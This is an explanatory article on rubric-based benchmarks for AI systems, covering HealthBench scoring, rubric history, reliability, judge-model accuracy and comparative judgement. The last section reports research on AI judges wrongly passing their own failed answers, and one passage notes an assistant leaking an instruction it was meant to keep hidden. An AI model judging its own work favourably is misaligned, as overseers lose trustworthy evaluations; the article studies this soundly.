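# Rubrics and benchmark comparisons in decisions about AI systems

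## What is a rubric-based benchmark, and what decisions rest on it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI systems. In the simplest kind, each question has one correct answer and a program counts the matches. A rubric-based benchmark uses a rubric instead of an answer key. The rubric is a written list of criteria, often worth different numbers of points, and a judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another AI model. Researchers use these benchmarks for medical advice, research reports and other work where many different answers can be good.

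Medical advice shows why an answer key fails. Two sound replies to a question about a sudden headache may hardly share a sentence, while a third repeats most of the first but leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. With the first reply as the reference, a program that counts shared words would score the third above the second. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared scoring methods on 200 varied tasks. Word overlap with a reference answer correlated at only 0.33 with human scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The AI model GPT-4, working from written rubrics, reached 0.68. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls such tasks "non-verifiable" because no exact programmatic check can settle whether an answer succeeds. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is formally a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the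 known one.

### One answer's way through HealthBench

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) says that it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria, and *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, so a reply that meets one loses points, while positive criteria describe things a good reply does.

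Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's open-source collection, illustrates the steps with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she fears needles and low blood sugar. The system under test writes the next reply. Four criteria add points for explaining why she needs insulin (+5), telling her what to monitor (+7), addressing her fear of needles (+6) and sending her to her doctor about the dose (+4). Two others subtract points for invented clinical information (−8) and an overly complex explanation (−2). A judge model checks the conversation against one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met". The sample reply meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it scores 22 out of 22. If it had also invented a clinical detail, it would have scored 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

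The general formula is:

score of one answer = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points in the rubric)

Suppose a shorter rubric has criteria worth +5, +3, +2 and −4. The denominator is the sum of the positive points only, so a faultless answer can always reach 1. An answer that meets the first, third and fourth criteria scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. An answer that meets only the +3 criterion also scores 0.3, even though the first answer is fairly complete but contains a fault and the second is thin but harmless.

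An answer's total can fall below zero. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a reply to a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding while the blood pressure drops. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluids and loses 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. It misses two further criteria worth 10 and 8, so its score is −3 / 25, or −0.12. HealthBench keeps such negative scores and limits only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1, as Inspect Evals and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explain. The code in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of clinical evidence summaries, does the same by design. With identical verdicts from the judge, three answers scoring 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 average 0.2 under HealthBench's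 rule and 0.4 if negative scores are first raised to zero.

People compare models by their mean score over all conversations. In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran four models on 250 of the conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, GPT-5.1 0.502, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.443 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.415. Newer models are also tested on HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives scores out of 100, adjusted for answer length, of 59.1 for GPT-5.6-sol, 57.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 43.1 for its own model.

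### From essay marking to AI training

Rubrics come from schools. The word, from the Latin *ruber*, first meant the red headings in manuscripts. Specialists who marked student compositions began using it for their scoring rules only in the later twentieth century, according to James Popham's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997). The practice is older. *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment, describes a scale that Milo Hillegas made in 1912 from sample compositions, ranging from near-gibberish he wrote himself to Jane Austen and the Brontës. Teachers looked for the sample nearest to a pupil's essay, and principals soon used the results to rate the teachers. A year after the scale appeared, the school administrator Franklin Johnson objected that it captured neither the content of an essay nor its originality, and compared it to weighing material with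 a yardstick.

Teachers' disagreement over marks had prompted these scales, and it persisted. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 distinguished readers from six fields to grade 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine grades and no common standard. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven different grades. The study traced most of the systematic differences to five "schools of thought" among the readers. It yielded five categories for readers to score separately: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. *What Is Old Is New Again* describes the result as perhaps the first modern writing rubric.

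AI researchers took up the method in earnest in 2023. Ye and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 on skills drawn from a list of twelve, including factuality, completeness and harmlessness, with people or GPT-4 as judges. A few months later, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained an open judge model on 1,000 rubrics, which GPT-4 had expanded from 50 that the researchers wrote by hand. The model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. In 2025, HealthBench instead used criteria written by experts in the field on a large scale. Zheng and colleagues followed with 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, each with 30 criteria. Most of these newer lists omit descriptions of several levels of quality, which Popham thought essential to a rubric, and graders judge only whether an answer meets each criterion.

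Developers now use rubrics to train systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for the better ones. A weighted sum of rubric verdicts can serve as that reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles guided an AI model's feedback on answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubric rewards are used even in mathematics, where an answer key exists, because a rubric can penalise spurious reasoning behind a correct result.

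### What a score can be wrong about

The complaints of 1913 and 1961 concern different problems, which measurement specialists distinguish as problems of validity and reliability. The *construct* is the property that a benchmark's makers want to measure. For HealthBench, it is the quality of an AI system's replies in health conversations. *Validity* is how well a score supports a claim based on it. A high HealthBench mean is fair evidence about written replies to similar prompts, but much weaker evidence that patients will recover sooner. Johnson's yardstick objection was about validity. *Reliability* is how consistent a score or ranking is when someone repeats the measurement. The 1961 readers' grades had low reliability, with a median correlation of 0.31 between one reader's grades and another's.

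Error in a score also comes in two forms. *Noise* is random variation, such as a judge model calling a borderline reply acceptable on one run and unacceptable on the next, and it shrinks as more data are averaged. *Systematic error* pushes scores in one direction, as when one physician is stricter than the rest on every case, and does not shrink with more data. In HealthBench, physicians who checked the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to consistent differences between individual physicians.

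AI judges can introduce systematic error too. Inspect Evals ran the same 5,000 conversations as OpenAI but used a small model, GPT-4o mini, as judge. GPT-4o scored 0.32, matching OpenAI's published figure, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, where OpenAI had reported 0.16. This shrank the gap between the two models from 0.16 to 0.10. Over 5,000 conversations, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large change in GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, and the change of judge is the most likely cause. It therefore helps to distinguish the *prompt set*, the questions, from the *scorer*, which is everything that turns an answer into a score: the judge, its instructions, the rubric, the scale and any threshold.

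The *standard error* measures noise as the typical distance between an estimated score and the score that unlimited data would give. For independent items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For o3 it was 0.021 on 250 conversations and would be about 0.005 on all 5,000. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the unlimited-data score 95% of the time. It extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so o3's score of 0.505 has an interval from 0.46 to 0.55. The interval accounts only for noise, so a judge that favours long answers shifts the whole interval without changing its width.

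### Choosing, releasing, repairing

A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better for its own kind of question. The absolute scores matter little, since a judge that is equally harsh on both doesn't change their order. The hospital needs both systems' answers to the same prompts, and a difference that holds under a different judge. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. Gemini DeepResearch scored higher than OpenAI DeepResearch under both of their judges, by 0.692 to 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.810 to 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only the first gap was larger than chance would readily explain. Grok3 DeepSearch scored lowest under both. A buyer could rule out Grok3 on this evidence with more confidence than it could choose between the other two.

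The decision to release a system depends on how well it performs in absolute terms, which is hard to judge from a mean rubric score. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13 on HealthBench, according to results reproduced by Inspect Evals, but this doesn't show that physicians are unfit to answer patients. Physicians also scored low when Zheng and colleagues asked them to answer a sample of cases from their benchmark, meeting about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. The researchers therefore set the benchmark's threshold at 10, and they state that the resulting score is not a "clinical deployment pass/fail rule".

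An average can also hide the failures that matter most to a release decision. Emergency referrals make up 482 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, so if a system's score on them fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the overall mean would drop by only about 0.05. Whoever decides on a release needs to know how often the system fails severely in realistic use, including in ways the rubric's writers did not foresee. They also need some idea of how much harm a wrong release would do compared with a needless delay.

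Developers trying to fix a system can learn a lot from the verdicts on individual criteria but almost nothing from the total score. HealthBench labels each criterion by the quality it concerns, such as accuracy, completeness or awareness of context, so a developer can see that a system states facts correctly but rarely asks for missing information. Rao and Callison-Burch used per-criterion scores and explanations to revise an AI agent's instructions. The evidence to look for is the same failure across many prompts, and someone has to read the answers because the judge may have been wrong. Popham's ASCD article warned teachers that pupils drilled on one performance test may do poorly on another test of the same skill. Similarly, a developer who has tuned a system against particular criteria needs fresh prompts to check whether a fault is gone, because the prompts that exposed it are poor evidence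 that it has been fixed.

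## Which choices in writing a rubric change the scores?

The rubric for HealthBench's insulin question could have been different in almost every part. It could have combined the four things a good reply should do into one criterion, had the judge mark each from 1 to 5, or deducted 2 points instead of 8 for an invented fact. Some of these choices change scores a great deal, while others hardly matter, at least when the aim is only to tell which of two answers is better.

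### Wording a criterion

A criterion such as "explains why she needs insulin and tells her what to monitor" contains two conditions. If a reply meets only one, neither "met" nor "not met" is quite right, and two judges may score it differently. Splitting the criterion removes this doubt and allows partial credit. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for one condition per criterion in *Rubricon*, their method for writing rubrics automatically. They also want each criterion to make sense on its own, because their judge model sees only the answer and that criterion, without the question. It could apply "names metformin" but not "names the right drug".

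Splitting criteria makes the list longer and adds verdicts to pay for. It can also give a topic more weight by accident, since a topic divided into five criteria counts five times as much unless someone lowers the points for each. Some successful rubrics combine several requirements in one criterion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained a model to write rubrics, and one of its criteria for a report on the Taj Mahal covers four building materials and several construction methods. The largest version of that model still came closer to expert rankings than any of the seven general-purpose models in the comparison.

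A general criterion such as "is complete" fits every question, so one rubric can serve a whole benchmark. A task-specific criterion states what completeness requires for a particular question. Writing these criteria takes an expert's time for each question but leaves the judge less to work out. A list of specific points can still miss medical errors that its writer did not foresee. Specific criteria can also require the wrong things. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for Java code to translate every possible query from one database language to another, which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this. A model-written rubric instead required particular software libraries, and the judge using it rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that claimed to handle everything.

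Making a rubric more elaborate can make a model's scores less accurate. For the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues had a model rewrite experts' rubrics with a persona for the grader, explicit decision rules and examples. This made little difference to most model judges on student essays. On HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 0.10 to 0.44, where 0 would be perfect agreement with human graders.

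The writer must also choose between a yes/no verdict and a scale. A scale can record that an answer is middling, but the judge must then draw several boundaries instead of one. Rao and Callison-Burch built a test of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that uses both kinds. Their judge matched the reference label on factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one step in 85% to 93%. Part of this gap arises because a guess between two labels is right more often than a guess among several. On measures that correct for chance, agreement was 0.72 for naturalness and 0.64 for factual accuracy, although the measure for graded criteria also counts near misses as partial agreement. The test has only one yes/no criterion, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.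 Zhang and colleagues, who use only yes/no checks, accept that these may suit creative writing poorly.

Graded examples can help a judge place the boundary between verdicts. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge agreed with human graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five.

### Flat lists and trees

A rubric can be a flat list or a tree, in which broad qualities divide into narrower ones and only the narrowest are judged. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, studied what the tree contributes. They took 1,500 cases, half from HealthBench and half from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and manually arranged each case's expert criteria into a tree.

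GLM-4.7-Flash wrote two rubrics for each case, a flat list of criteria and a tree. To build the tree, it started from "overall response quality" and decided at each point whether to divide further. Another model then checked how many of the experts' criteria each rubric covered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the checker, trees covered 57.4% and flat lists 52.2%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 43.9% and 42.1%, so changing the checker affected the measured coverage more than changing the structure did.

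Building a tree also takes more calls to the model. To allow for this, the researchers generated flat lists an equal number of times and averaged their coverage, which was 56.8% with DeepSeek and 41.1% with Llama. The tree covered only 0.6 points more than this average with one checker and 2.8 more with the other. Because the repeated lists were averaged and not merged, the comparison does not show whether several flat lists combined would cover more than a tree.

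Qian and colleagues then tested whether the tree helps a judge. They took answers that met every expert criterion and edited them to break one criterion, several in the same branch, or several in different branches. The judge had to identify all the broken criteria and no others. DeepSeek succeeded on 26.8% of the answers with one broken criterion when it was given each criterion alone, and on 30.8% when it was also given the headings above the criterion. The headings raised the success rate for both judges and all three kinds of edit, by between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points.

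It is less clear that the meaning of the headings explains the gain. Correct headings did better than unrelated ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2 points. With DeepSeek and a single broken criterion, unrelated headings worked about as well as correct ones. Using the tree as a filter was worse than using no tree, and lowered performance by up to 7.5 points. The judge first picked the branches that looked faulty and then examined only those, so if it wrongly skipped a branch, it missed every fault below it.

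### Weights and totals

Points express how much each criterion matters. Tkachenko and colleagues give 5 points to a critical criterion, 3 to a major one and 1 to a minor one. In a rubric with one of each, an answer that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/9, or 0.56, while an answer that meets only the major and minor ones scores 4/9, or 0.44. With equal weights, the second answer would score higher, 0.67 to 0.33.

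Adding up points also lets small merits make up for a serious failure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the rubric required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose the one that met more criteria, even though its quarterback was fictional. Giving the requirement more points would only increase the penalty for failing it. If a requirement is absolute, the scoring rule has to fail any answer that doesn't meet it.

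Scores also depend on easily overlooked choices about how to total the points. HealthBench divides by the sum of the positive points, which is impossible if a rubric lists only faults. For such rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points incurred, so a reply with only the smaller of two faults worth −6 and −2 scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Their judges may also answer "cannot assess". Suppose an answer meets a 5-point criterion and fails a 2-point one, and the judge cannot assess a third worth 3 points. The score is 5/7, or 0.71, if the software skips the third criterion, and 5/10, or 0.50, if it counts that criterion as zero.

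Qian and colleagues found, however, that the method of combining verdicts into a score made little difference when comparing two answers. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four methods, which assigned weights either across the whole list or within each branch, with or without an adjustment designed to stop overlapping criteria from dominating. Depending on the method, the answer that people preferred scored higher in 72.2% to 73.2% of pairs with DeepSeek as judge, and in 71.3% to 73.3% with Llama. This finding does not extend to absolute scores, which can change a great deal with details such as how negative totals are treated.

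### Judging criteria together or one at a time

When a judge model marks every criterion in a single call, its overall impression of the answer can affect its verdict on each one, a problem known as the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore make a separate call for each criterion. For HealthBench, that means almost ten times as many calls per system.

Dev and colleagues tested whether such extra work makes the total more accurate. They used four sets of expert-graded material: 235 student essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest method was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for one grade. The alternatives included judging listed items separately, dividing the rubric into weighted subcriteria and automatically tuning the prompt.

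RAND's main finding is that a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from comparisons with weaker judge models, namely the 2023 version of Prometheus on the harmful requests and GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA logs. Those models also received the whole rubric in one prompt, so the reduction shows the benefit of a stronger judge and says little about the best way to present a rubric. For that, the useful comparison is between methods with the same judge:

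| Judge model | Biology answers, whole rubric | Biology answers, item by item | DNA logs, whole rubric | DNA logs, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

*Average error against expert grades; lower is better.*

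On the biology answers, some of which had 22 items to check, judging the items separately made the three smaller models more accurate and the two larger ones slightly less accurate. With 48 answers, only the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large compared with the noise. On the DNA logs, every model was more accurate with the whole rubric. Dividing the rubric into subcriteria clearly reduced accuracy on the harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.10 to 0.24. All five models are now old, and stronger ones probably gain even less accuracy from separate calls, but developers still need the separate verdicts to see what to fix.

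### Who writes the criteria

Expert criteria are expensive, so many developers ask a model to write them. Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy. Their benchmark has 1,147 questions, each with two answers and a record of which people preferred. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote the rubrics from the question alone.

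Seven models then judged the pairs under three conditions. They picked the preferred answer in 39% to 57% of cases without a rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. Replacing a model's rubric with a human one raised the rate by 22 to 28 points for every model, far more than any effect of structure or aggregation in Qian and colleagues' experiments. The gap was wider on safety questions, at 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones, because models seldom wrote that a good answer should refuse.

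The machine-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and 54% to 76% of the machine-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinated, which is too harsh for some of them, since Qian and colleagues found that 9% to 27% of machine-written criteria were valid points missing from the expert list. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from sampling 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, whereas two human criteria per question brought it to 75%, and eight brought it to 85%.

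Two other studies compared whole rankings. Chen and colleagues collected answers from eight models to 700 questions on health, finance, law and research, and ranked the answers to each question once with an expert rubric and once with a machine-written one. The average rank correlation was 0.434 when GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and 0.457 when the best version of their own model did. They trained their model by having it write several rubrics for each question and rewarding it when an answer written to satisfy one rubric also did well under the others. Among the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest, the correlation was no higher than 0.21 for any rubric-writing model. This is a serious limitation because buyers usually have to choose between systems near the top.

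Tkachenko and colleagues start from five draft rubrics and keep the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. They then add criteria for faults the draft overlooked and remove any that weak answers pass more often than strong ones. Their rubrics' correlation with expert rankings averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, from 0.385 on consumer questions to 0.516 on finance and law. The next best method averaged 0.393. The researchers recommend that experts always review the resulting rubric.

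These correlations are for the answers to one question at a time. Rankings of systems average over hundreds of questions, so they could agree much more closely, unless the machine-written criteria err in the same direction across questions. A correlation of 1 is also unrealistic, since two experts would not write identical rubrics.

Qian and colleagues tested choosing criteria by their behaviour on real answers. For each of 750 questions, they collected six answers of deliberately varied quality and had two judge models score them on candidate criteria. They favoured criteria whose scores differed between answers but not between judges. The selected criteria separated new answers better than the others, but 17.8% of those selected were invalid for the task. A criterion about length, for example, can separate answers and get similar scores from both judges while having nothing to do with quality.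 When the researchers filtered the candidates for meaning first, no invalid criteria remained.

The filtered criteria picked the preferred answer in 49.9% of pairs, compared with 48.1% for criteria that a model wrote without special instructions. Both figures are close to chance, so the result supports the method only weakly. The researchers then combined a tree, the filter for meaning and the test on real answers in a system called ARTS-Hybrid, which came first on five of six other sets of answer pairs. Removing the filter lowered its accuracy on one of these sets from 64.3% to 50.4%. On three of the six sets, the judge was less accurate with rubrics that a model wrote from the question in a single pass than with no rubric.

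### Asking which answer is better

All these methods require someone to say in advance what makes an answer good. In the main alternative, comparative judgement, an expert reads two answers and picks the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

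To get answers of known quality, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance, and generated 50 versions at each level for every task. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers, alternating between scoring three with the rubric on one task and comparing three pairs on the next. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

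The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, that answer scored higher in 54.2%, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7. The researchers then combined the preferences for each task with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every quality level *a* a strength θ such that

probability that *a* is preferred to *b* = exp(θ_a) / (exp(θ_a) + exp(θ_b))

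A difference of 0.7 in strength corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. The resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 for average rubric scores. The correlations are much further apart than the win rates because each task had about 17 judgements for every pair of levels. If single judgements are independent and right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time, but pooling helps far less when single judgements are right only about half the time.

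Length explains a good part of the result. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later rejudged 300 pairs in which the researchers had replaced the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter hurt them, they would have won about 57% of the time at equal length. That is a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures come from different samples and nobody scored the new versions with the rubrics. Longer legal answers may also contain more useful analysis, so some of the preference for length could be justified.

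The rubrics may have been a poor match for this test. On about three quarters of criteria, answers from different levels received the same points, which suggests that the rubrics seldom covered the qualities the instructions had varied. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, better answers also earned more positive points but lost them again through deductions. Removing the deductions brought the order much closer to the intended one, but made little difference to the lawyers' own scores.

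Comparative judgement is quick, needs no written criteria, and can take in qualities that experts recognise but struggle to list, such as persuasive force. It suits a law firm choosing between two assistants, provided that their answers are of similar length. However, preferences alone do not show why an answer won, and the winning answer may still be unfit to send to a client. Rubric scores leave a record that others can check criterion by criterion, which developers need to fix problems and regulators may want for an audit. Yang and colleagues suggest giving experts the rubric as a guide while they compare two answers.

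## How far can the judges be trusted?

Checking a judge requires correct verdicts to compare its verdicts with. For most criteria, only human experts can provide these, and experts often disagree, which limits what any check can show.

### How often experts disagree

The 22.5% disagreement rate among HealthBench's physicians comes from 60,896 verdicts by 186 people. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Neither the physicians' specialties nor the wording of the criteria explained much of the case-specific variation. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when medicine itself had no settled answer and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Fuller prompts should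 therefore remove some disagreement, although whether and why a case was uncertain explains only about 3% of it. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from physicians' own inconsistency.

The simplest measure of agreement is *raw agreement*, the share of verdicts on which two judges coincide. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common. About 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

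kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Real pairs agreed in about 78% of cases, so kappa is roughly (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Macro-F1* gives both verdicts equal weight by averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it identifies. The judge that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.435. Some studies instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge gets right. The same judge would score 50%.

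For their Chinese clinical benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians mark the same 82,500 criteria on answers from 11 systems. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's. Disagreements were often about plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. Experts' marks can therefore be less reliable for one system than for another.

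These figures limit how closely even a perfect judge could agree with physicians. Suppose every case has a right verdict and each physician independently misses it with probability *e*. Two physicians then disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a disagreement rate of 22% implies *e* is about 13%. A perfect judge would match any one physician only about 87% of the time. GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI tested for HealthBench, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, while physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

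### AI judges against human verdicts

Other studies have also found AI judges close to the human level of agreement. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from consultations at a Chinese internet hospital, including the patients' own photographs and test reports. A panel of physicians and three AI judges marked Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 cases against 1,797 criteria. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but is less affected when one verdict is much more common. AC1 was 0.81 to 0.83 between the judges and the physicians and 0.87 to 0.89 among the judges, so the judges agreed with the physicians nearly as well as with one another.

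The judges were slightly stricter than the physicians on individual verdicts, and this added up to a gap of 7 to 10 points in the total scores. The physicians gave Claude's replies 59.5 out of 100, while the judges gave them between 49.3 and 52.7. Most of the disagreement was on positive criteria, for which the physicians awarded credit more readily. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 was stricter than physicians. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while their two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its agreement with the two groups, measured by macro-F1, was 0.844 and 0.808, compared with 0.779 and 0.738 for GPT-5.1. The two judges' rankings shared four of the top five systems but only two of the top three.

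AI judges can be more lenient than human ones. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four were too lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points on average. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was only 1.1 points too strict on average, but its score for a single answer was typically 10.2 points from the human one. Its errors in both directions largely cancelled out, so it was much better at estimating an average than at marking one answer. All five had more trouble with cultural questions than with linguistic ones, especially with criteria that rely on a native speaker's unstated knowledge.

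The work of AI agents is harder to judge because the evidence may be scattered through a long record. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a piece of agent work. Research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments) account for 1,615 pairs, and logs of coding agents averaging 49,400 tokens account for the other 843. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81), and then settled their differences. The kappa is far above the physicians' 0.37, partly because the researchers had first removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify.

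On this cleaner material, the best judges were about as accurate as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, where the human annotators averaged 94.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding logs, against 90.5% for people. Judges typically erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, a coding assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key, but in doing so disclosed an instruction it was supposed to keep hidden. The criterion concerned that instruction, but the judge passed the answer because the assistant had refused to reveal the key.

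For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected difficult verdicts on whether answers followed instructions. Four AI judges marked all of an answer's criteria in one call, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which they agreed. The judges then examined each disputed criterion separately. The 2,034 on which they now agreed became the "easy" set. For the others, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the "hard" set, and the researchers discarded the rest.

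GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard one, little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55.7% on the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. The result for o3 is partly circular, since o3 helped to set the labels. When people checked 160 of the labels, they agreed with 85%, so small differences between the top scores mean little. The figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because even the easy set contains only criteria that were disputed at first.

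Both studies found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning, its balanced accuracy in Pan and colleagues' test was 82.2% with a separate call for each criterion and 70.4% with the whole list in one call. On the coding logs, putting four or five criteria in one call lowered the accuracy of every judge that Peng and colleagues tested, often by more than 10 points, but it made little difference on research reports. The RAND study found the opposite on the DNA logs, but that result concerned the total grade, in which wrong verdicts on different criteria can cancel out.

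### Judges that favour their own answers

Comparisons are least reliable when a judge treats some systems differently from others, and the best-documented case is a model judging itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having 12 models answer the same questions and judge one another. They began with benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion, so the correct verdicts were known. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems whose unit tests served as criteria.

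For each judge, the researchers took the criteria that its own answers had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They divided this rate by the corresponding rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so the ratio of 20 compares two small error rates. On IFEval, all but one of the ratios were above 1, but only two exceeded it by more than chance would explain.

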